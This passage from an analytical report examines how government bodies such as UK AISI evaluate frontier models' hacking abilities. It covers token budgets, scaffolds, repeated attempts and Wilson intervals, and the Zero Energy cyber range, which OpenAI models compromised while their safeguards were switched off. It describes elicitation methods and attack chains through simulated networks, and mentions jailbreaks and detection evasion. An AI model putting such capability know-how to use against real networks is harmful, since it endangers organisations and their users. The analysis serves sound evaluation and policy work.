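Legal powers would help most where a developer's reluctance is the main obstacle. A company may not want to reveal an internal model, a list of accidents or the full record of its own safety tests. An evaluator that can demand these things will learn more than one that can only request them. An evaluator with the right to inspect a company's systems could also discover things the company doesn't know. Virkkunen said developers sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. An inspector might find this out by reading the logs, but couldn't by sending the company written questions.

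Compulsion would do less to improve a capability score. Getting the best performance from a model takes skill, and often help from people who know the model well. OpenAI had a strong incentive to explain which settings were holding back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, because changing them raised the score. A company facing a fine or recall would have much less incentive to explain how to make its model better at hacking. It could provide all the access the law requires and still withhold its best advice. The AI Office could partly overcome this by demanding the developer's test records and checking whether the Office's evaluators had matched the best results in them.

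The AI Office also needs people and equipment. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, writes that UK AISI can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary. Technology specialists at the AI Office have one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. The job of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024, was still vacant when Farrell wrote in April, but Mätzler reports that it has since been filled. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Farrell wants to combine British expertise with European enforcement powers, which seems more promising than relying on either alone.

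An evaluation that gives regulators better evidence may not do the same for the public. The Commission must protect business secrets, and its outside experts must keep sensitive information confidential. A compulsory evaluation could therefore lead to a fine without giving outsiders enough detail to judge the test. UK AISI's voluntary tests, by contrast, have already produced detailed public results on named models.

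European law also cannot override an American order. If the US government forbade a company to share a model with foreigners, as it did in June, the EU could keep that model off its market. But the company might give up European customers rather than break American law, and the AI Office would still have nothing to test. Compulsion works best when a developer wants to sell a model in Europe and its own government allows the export.

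Governments could also use their spending power. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to be eligible for American government contracts. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group wanted CAISI to lead the development of the requirements and a new office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. This would make it expensive to refuse a test, but also give companies a strong reason to make their models look harmless.

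## How much do test settings change the measured capability?

The settings an evaluator chooses for a test can turn a model's success into a failure. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Earlier that year, UK AISI had capped its hacking challenges at 50 million tokens. The same cap on Zero Energy would have made at least half of those runs fail.

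A score therefore belongs to a model in a particular configuration, which includes its token budget, reasoning effort, scaffold, number of attempts and safeguards.

### Token budgets

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model can use to keep tests affordable and comparable. For a long time these caps did little harm, because most models got stuck early and a bigger budget only added cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this was no longer true of hacking tests. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both used software that condenses the earlier history so a long run fits into what the model can read at once. Older and newer models both did better with a bigger budget, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the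 cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles a little over four and a half times between those points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A single run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but the total becomes expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each.

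In July, UK AISI extended the work to other fields in *More compute, more capability*. The underlying paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The table shows average gains, in percentage points, for the six models evaluated on the five tests outside hacking. The last column shows the gain from letting a model submit more than one answer in the same run.

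| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
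| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit, which it can't do when answering a medical question.

The July post also says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller because they were measured from a higher starting budget. Published TerminalBench results use from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the paper measures its gain from the top of that range. Readers need to know the starting budget to interpret a reported gain from more compute.

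Token budgets also change how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI measures progress in hacking by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, rather than every 67 to 91.

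The 14-hour estimate is rough. In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so unless UK AISI had added longer ones by July, the estimate goes beyond anything it tested. UK AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million cap, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap low partly for that reason and partly because a fixed cap and a simple scaffold let it compare new models with old ones, although these settings understate what all the models can do.

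McFadyen and her colleagues suggest that tests with small budgets show what people with few resources could do, and tests with large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. At current prices this distinction is weaker than it sounds, because an individual criminal could afford a run costing $10, or even $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

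Many models have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they think before each action. More effort usually helps on hard problems, though McFadyen and colleagues cite research in which longer reasoning made answers worse. In their own tests, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens of thinking per request, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. Under a fixed cap, more thinking also leaves fewer tokens for acting. A budget of 2.5 million tokens covers at most 156 requests with that much thinking, not counting the text the model reads.

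CAISI ran V4 Pro and its American rivals at settings their developers call "max" or "xhigh". These settings represent use by someone willing to wait and pay, while a default setting is closer to ordinary customer use. Each developer defines its own labels, so "max" on one model may not allow the same amount of thinking as "max" on another.

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score considerably. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another made the model write a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6.

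The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures shrinks it to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. But the results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, so evaluators can't assume that the problem will go away as models improve.

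A more elaborate scaffold may also score higher simply because it uses more tokens. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web agents that had extra memory and skill modules with a plain agent. Much of the modules' advantage disappeared once the plain agent could use a similar number of tokens. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that prompted the agent to stop and report difficulties used more tokens in every comparison, although the reasoning setting stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the extra tokens caused the better scores, since an agent that reaches a new level of a puzzle game keeps playing and therefore uses more tokens.

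A test with a simple scaffold roughly shows what someone could do with unmodified free software, while a test with a scaffold that engineers have tuned for weeks shows what the developer or a state hacking unit could do.

### Why CAISI's software scores run low

UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and the hacking challenges and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. UK AISI's limit is nominally at least a hundred times higher, but The Last Ones is a far longer job than most single bug fixes. CAISI also uses large budgets for long tasks. When it and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens, according to NIST.

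UK AISI and CAISI also count tokens differently. UK AISI's totals include everything the model reads and writes, while CAISI gives some kinds of token more weight than others, using weights set out in an earlier report. The difference can be large because an agent normally re-reads its history at every step. If the history averages 50,000 tokens over 200 steps, the model reads 10 million tokens, most of which it has already processed. Companies store that text and charge much less for it. DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro was $1.74 per million tokens of new input, but $0.0145 per million for stored text. If CAISI's weights discount stored text about as steeply, a million weighted tokens could equal tens of millions of ordinary ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that counting or ignoring stored tokens moves a performance curve sideways without changing its shape. Two evaluators could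 therefore measure the same performance but report very different token budgets for it.

CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), scaffold and token budget. Such settings can change scores a great deal. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

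V4 Pro's 74% can therefore be compared with the 81% that CAISI found for GPT-5.5, because both models had the same scaffold and budget, but not with figures that DeepSeek or anyone else obtained using another set-up. Even under equal conditions, if stronger models make better use of extra tokens, a tight shared cap will make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. UK AISI's own check was reassuring on this point, since V4 Pro still matched the same American models in hacking after a twentyfold increase in budget.

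### Attempts and feedback

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 30%, ten attempts give a 97% chance. An average score of 30% across many tasks doesn't imply the same improvement, because the model may solve 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts wouldn't raise the score.

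Ten attempts normally use ten times as many tokens as one, so McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total token budget. Switching to ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro the share rose only from 67% to 70%, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

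Scores also depend on whether the model is told that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Hackers usually have such feedback, since they can see whether they got in, but someone with a medical question doesn't. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any one of its answers was right. That overstates the model's usefulness, because a real user wouldn't know which answer to trust. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

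The best result from many attempts is a suitable measure when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant when defenders would notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

### Safeguards switched off

Switching off safeguards raises the score on any task that the model would otherwise refuse. UK AISI disables some safety filters to see a model's full abilities, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. It tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their safeguards disabled. Such a test represents the access available to someone who has found a reliable jailbreak, stolen the weights or removed the refusals from an open-weight model, and to security firms that receive a less restricted version from the developer.

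The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported UK AISI's statement that its Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This reasonably describes the models' underlying skill, although a mistake in the network's set-up gave them an easier start than UK AISI intended. The same result may greatly overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the models, because the customer's requests still have to get past refusals and filters. Mathur quotes the institute's reminder that safeguards and monitoring stand between a controlled test and a real attack.

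### How does an evaluator know that it has tried hard enough?

No evaluator can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist. In July 2025 UK AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to make the search for better prompts more systematic. Staff first measure a baseline so that they can tell whether a technique helps. They plan their analysis and run a small pilot. Then they find and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might raise the score. They record failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

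The protocol also warns against data leakage. If staff tune a prompt on the same tasks they report, the score will partly reflect the tuning, so they need to develop the prompt on one set of tasks and test it on another. UK AISI also matches its techniques to different attackers, because a lone amateur may not be able to build what a team of engineers can. The institute cites research that good elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute.

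Transcripts provide the most direct evidence that something is still limiting a model's performance. In one case study, UK AISI staff examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*).

Evaluators can also check whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀(2) to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scored 58% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, the gain would be 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points. They treat a gain under 1 point as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened. By this standard, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that took UK AISI's hacking challenges.

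A score that levels off as the token budget grows is harder to interpret than one that keeps rising. On The Last Ones, two models levelled off before 100 million tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps by then, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been stuck, and a different scaffold might have helped it get further. UK AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that additional tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

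Irregular proposes tracking *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at $2 each and one succeeds. The cost per success is $40. At $10 an attempt, eight succeed and it falls to $25. At $30 an attempt, nine succeed and it rises to about $67. A criminal who wants cheap results has no reason to spend past the point where the cost per success is lowest. But an attacker with one valuable target might pay for the ninth success, so that point doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability.

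### What can ten runs show?

Long tests are slow, so evaluators often publish results from ten or so attempts. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express how uncertain such a result is. If a model succeeds in a share s of n attempts, the 95% interval contains every true success rate p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In other words, it contains the rates that would make the observed result unsurprising.

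| Result | Model and test | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 2% to 40% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report | 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April, GPT-5.5 in May, The Last Ones | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 76% to 100% |

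The two Mythos Preview checkpoints had ten runs each, and their intervals overlap. An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At $168 a run, those 84 runs would cost roughly $14,000, which a government can afford. Time may be the bigger obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours.

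Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a model with a true success rate of 76% would still solve Zero Energy 12 times in a row about 4% of the time. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The lower end of its confidence interval is 74% if that run is excluded and 65% if it counts as a failure. Excluding it seems right, because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but evaluators should report how many runs they dropped and why.

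UK AISI has published two different results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Its first was 2 completions in 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported, and its later post in May gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. UK AISI may have run a fresh set of ten, or it may have corrected or extended one of the original runs. If it ran a new set, chance is enough to explain the change, because two sets of ten by a model with a constant 25% success rate would produce different counts about 80% of the time. The extra completion is not evidence that GPT-5.5 improved.

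Small samples are most misleading when the result is zero. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

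## What do simulated networks leave out?

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are cyber ranges, simulated networks that leave out some of the things that protect real companies and some that make them vulnerable. More runs would therefore give a better estimate of how often a model can break into these ranges, but not of how often it could break into a real company.

### How a cyber range works

In most of UK AISI's ranges, experts arrange the computers, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack that begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. This leaves out the first stage of many real intrusions, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password.

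The model works from one computer on the network. It looks for other machines, takes one over by exploiting a weakness, and uses what it finds there, often an account with wider permissions, to reach the next. Evaluators record how many steps the model completes and how many runs reach the end. Counting steps measures partial progress, which is useful while most models never finish.

Capture-the-flag tasks cover many of the same skills, but one at a time. Each task gives the model a system that is guaranteed to contain a weakness. On a range, the model also has to choose which machines to attack, keep track of what it learned hours earlier and recover from mistakes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It finished the range The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

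Long chains magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, and a run ends at the first failure. At 90% per step, the model would finish about 3% of the time. It would need 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. In real runs, some steps are harder than others and a model can retry. But the calculation shows how a model could go from three completions in ten runs to six, as Mythos Preview did between April and May, without a large gain in skill at any single step.

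Building a range takes specialists, and UK AISI worked on its early ranges with SpecterOps, an American security company that also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. SpecterOps also helped build Zero Energy. Networks that share a designer may have similar designs, so success on several of them is slightly weaker evidence of general skill than success on networks with unrelated designers.

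### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to a complete takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, but it averaged 22 steps in April. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did.

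When a range's steps form a fixed chain, a model that gets stuck early cannot show its skill at the later steps. This happened in April on Cooling Tower, the range that simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview did not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing that comes before the industrial equipment. UK AISI therefore warned against using the result to draw conclusions about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

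At the end of April, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If that is right, a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to, and government evaluators would have reason to test every strong new model, even when its developer makes no claims about hacking.

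UK AISI attached three main caveats to the April result. The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked the defensive software that companies often use, and did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. The lack of a penalty changes which tactics work. A model can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine in a range without consequence, but in a monitored network the same behaviour might lead defenders to stop the attack within minutes.

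The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also predicted that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

### A network with no planted route

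UK AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend their computers. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the subject of UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security, drawing on UK AISI's technical report, describes a network in three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each part has its own Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages who can log in to what, so an attacker who controls one part doesn't automatically control the others. Users log in through a single sign-on service, and administrators have a separate workstation for sensitive tasks. The network's computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic. Endpoint protection,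 software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity, runs automatically.

The models started on a machine with standard security-testing tools. They could reach the network but had no login for it. Their goal was to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this kind can be as useful to an attacker as the password itself. UK AISI told the models the goal and gave them no hints, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

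The designers of Zero Energy, unlike those of The Last Ones, did not deliberately include a path to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route. A model therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar sequence of planted weaknesses. Without a planned route, evaluators also had no fixed list of steps to count, and a run passed only if the model produced the correct hash.

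| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Many headlines gave a time of five hours. Engadget's article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains further down that this was the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much, and it is the better guide to what an attacker should expect to spend. The fastest run still matters to defenders, because they can't count on having 15 hours to respond.

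The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices and cover only the model's tokens. They leave out the work of getting past safeguards and gaining initial access to a network.

### How big was the jump?

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. This is better evidence of rapid progress than a comparison with The Last Ones, because both models attacked the same network. But when a long attack is scored only as pass or fail, a moderate gain in skill can raise the success rate from 0% to 100%.

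The company Irregular tested the same two models, and its results suggest a less abrupt change. On its CyScenarioBench suite, which covers complete attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery from mistakes, Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Astra 59%. The tasks differ from Zero Energy, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a doubling in two months is still fast.

UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. CursDeGuvernare reports that UK AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. The failed forecast is informative because UK AISI built the network, knew it well and had little reason to underrate it. The institute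 may have underestimated the models, overestimated its own defences, or both. The router fault described below suggests that it overestimated its defences at least somewhat.

The models' behaviour also surprised the institute. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. UK AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a model could follow a planted route through them without doing original research. However, Sol did attempt Zero Energy and failed.

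All three models come from OpenAI, so the result can't yet be used to rank OpenAI above Anthropic or Google. UK AISI says it expects to test other developers' models.

### Which conditions helped the models?

Some test conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. Their effect also depends on whether the result is used to measure the models' skill or to forecast success against a well-defended organisation, so the table separates these two uses.

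| Condition | As a measure of skill | As a forecast against a defended organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards off | Fair; refusals would hide skill | Too high for users of the public model |
| Internet off | Too low | Too low |
| Endpoint protection, but no security team | No evidence on avoiding human defenders | Too high |
| Credential Guard off | Possibly too high | Too high where the organisation uses it |
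| Patches from before September 2026 | Possibly too high | Too high where the organisation updates promptly |
| No cloud services or real users | Unclear | Unclear |
| Limited budget and scaffold | Too low | Too low |
| Misconfigured router | Too high for getting in from outside | Too high for an attacker who starts outside |

UK AISI used separate monitoring to keep the models within the bounds of the test while the cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that customers need separate verification to use its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

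The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download missing tools. They had to rely on what they had learned in training and whatever was on the starting machine.

Credential Guard is a Windows feature that keeps certain login secrets in a protected area of a computer's memory. UK AISI turned it off because it didn't work well on a simulated network, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. This could have made the test easier, since the goal was to recover a login secret, but it would have made no difference if the secret was taken from somewhere the feature doesn't protect.

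The older patches are a smaller concern. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind on updates, but many organisations are further behind. The delay would have helped the models only if their attacks relied on a flaw that a later update fixed.

### The router fault

UK AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into its outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal servers directly, although they still had no passwords. Diario TI reports that UK AISI's own checks missed the fault. In a statement quoted by Mathur, the institute described the result as "assumed compromise", a term security testers use when a test starts as if an attacker has already got in.

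This weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened company from outside, but it matters less for the claim about what they can do once inside. Real attackers often get inside by stealing a password or fooling an employee, and many organisations plan their defences on the assumption that someone eventually will. Zero Energy therefore still shows a lot about how much harm such an intruder could do.

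The fault also made the network less secure than its designers believed, which partly explains why their forecast was wrong. Nobody knows whether the models would have found another way in without the fault. UK AISI plans to isolate the network better and test the models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If the models succeed from both, the router will have made little difference, but if they succeed only from inside, most news reports will have interpreted the December result too broadly.

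Real networks also contain unplanned mistakes, and models can find them. In July 2026 UK AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud research platform. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data. The search that found it cost less than £150 in tokens. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

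### Does a smaller network make the test easier?

The cloud exercise is relevant to another gap in Zero Energy, which has no cloud services. UK AISI acknowledges that a fully self-hosted network is unusual today, because most organisations rely on outside companies to manage logins and security. Those companies may defend their services better than a typical office defends its own servers. But every service adds settings that someone can get wrong, and the institute's own platform contained such an error. It is therefore hard to tell whether the lack of cloud services makes Zero Energy easier or harder to attack.

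Simulated networks leave out real users, who make mistakes that help attackers but also notice odd activity on their screens. A small network gives a model fewer machines to search and fewer dead ends. It also lacks the forgotten servers and old software that build up in a real company.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives an idea of what more ordinary weaknesses look like. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used a simulated technology company with about 20 machines, where equipment still had its factory passwords and several services shared the same password. The designers of Zero Energy had removed obvious mistakes of this kind. UNIAN reports that the NCSC thought Zero Energy was probably better protected than many real company networks. For organisations like those, a forecast based on Zero Energy could be too low, even though the same forecast would be too high for a bank with a good security team.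 (Mathur's article calls Zero Energy itself "weakly defended", but UK AISI uses that description for The Last Ones.)

The narrow goal also makes the result hard to apply to real crimes. An attacker with an administrator's password hash could do great damage, but a thief would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out, and a blackmailer would still have to lock enough files to make the company pay. Each extra stage takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

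### What could a security team change?

No person or AI system responded to alerts on Zero Energy. This is probably the most important difference from a well-defended organisation, where a security team can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen login or shut down part of the network during an attack.

When a network has defenders, an attacker's speed matters as well as its skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape notice about 1% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape notice about 20% of the time, and one lasting 5.3 hours, the fastest run's time, about 57%. Both models have perfect records on Zero Energy, but in this example the newer one would be about 18 times as likely to get through a defended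 network.

The true figures could be higher or lower. An attacker might work at night, when fewer people are watching, or instruct the model to move slowly and quietly. Defenders get most of their chances to detect the attack when the attacker does something conspicuous, which doesn't happen at a steady hourly rate.

Some evidence suggests that the Astra models' progress did not extend to avoiding detection, the skill that Zero Energy left out. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges were a small set of isolated tasks, and Irregular's post did not report results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

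Defenders can use AI too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI defenders to simulated networks, and in one set-up they stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. This shows that a range can include an active defence at reasonable cost. But the experiment dates from April, before OpenAI released either Astra model, and a stronger attacker might have done better against the same defenders.

In April, UK AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no real-time incident response. Human defenders would be expensive over dozens of runs that each last many hours, and results would vary with their skill and tiredness. AI defenders are cheaper and make tests easier to repeat, but unrealistic defenders would make the scores less informative.

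### How can an easier test produce a lower bound?

UK AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling," but also lists conditions that helped the models. The two are consistent if the floor refers to the models' skill and the helpful conditions to the networks they attacked.

Let s(e, n) be a model's success rate when someone puts effort e into an attack on network n. Effort here includes the token budget, the scaffold and any human help. UK AISI measured s(e₀, n₀), where e₀ is the effort it made and n₀ is Zero Energy as it actually stood during the tests. An attacker with more resources could always choose to use only e₀. The best success rate that anyone could achieve against that network is therefore at least s(e₀, n₀):

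max over e of s(e, n₀) ≥ s(e₀, n₀).

The result is a floor only with respect to how the models were run. UK AISI says that a larger budget, a better scaffold or a person guiding the model could each improve the results, and it thinks the models' novel behaviour points to abilities the test did not fully bring out. With only 12 runs, the true success rate under the test conditions is somewhat uncertain, but a perfect record still implies that it is high.

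The inequality holds only for n₀. For another network n₁ with a security team, current patches and a correctly configured router, s(e₀, n₁) could be much lower than s(e₀, n₀), and results from n₀ can't show whether extra effort would make up the difference. On a network with weaker defences, the success rate could stay near 100%. Strictly, the December result isn't even a lower bound for Zero Energy as its designers intended it, because the router fault changed the network that the models attacked.

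UK AISI's phrase does not mean that real attacks would succeed at least as often, though a reader could easily take it that way. The NCSC did not. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement depends on how badly many networks are defended as well as on what the models can do, and Zero Energy provides evidence only about the models.

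British officials had made a similar point before Zero Energy. In June, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post about trying frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, noted that tests in artificial environments give only limited understanding. Work on live government systems can show some of what those tests miss about defence, but nobody can responsibly measure attacks this way without the consent of the organisation under attack.

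The distinction also affects how far the government test supports OpenAI's claim that both Astra models reach its "Critical" level for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains the company's concern with this level, which covers models that can attack hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits the goal condition well, because the models received a goal and no hints. It fits the hardened-target condition less well, because the target had a disabled Windows protection, a router fault and nobody defending it. CursDeGuvernare reports that UK AISI regards the models' behaviour as support for OpenAI's rating. That seems fair, but the part of the claim about real, hardened systems still depends mainly on OpenAI's own assessments.

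## What changes when a test has live internet access?

UK AISI ran Zero Energy offline, but until July 2026 it normally gave models open internet access in its hacking tests. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and contact people who work for the target. A model tested without those options may fail at a task it would complete for a real attacker. But open access also lets the model reach people who never agreed to take part in a test.

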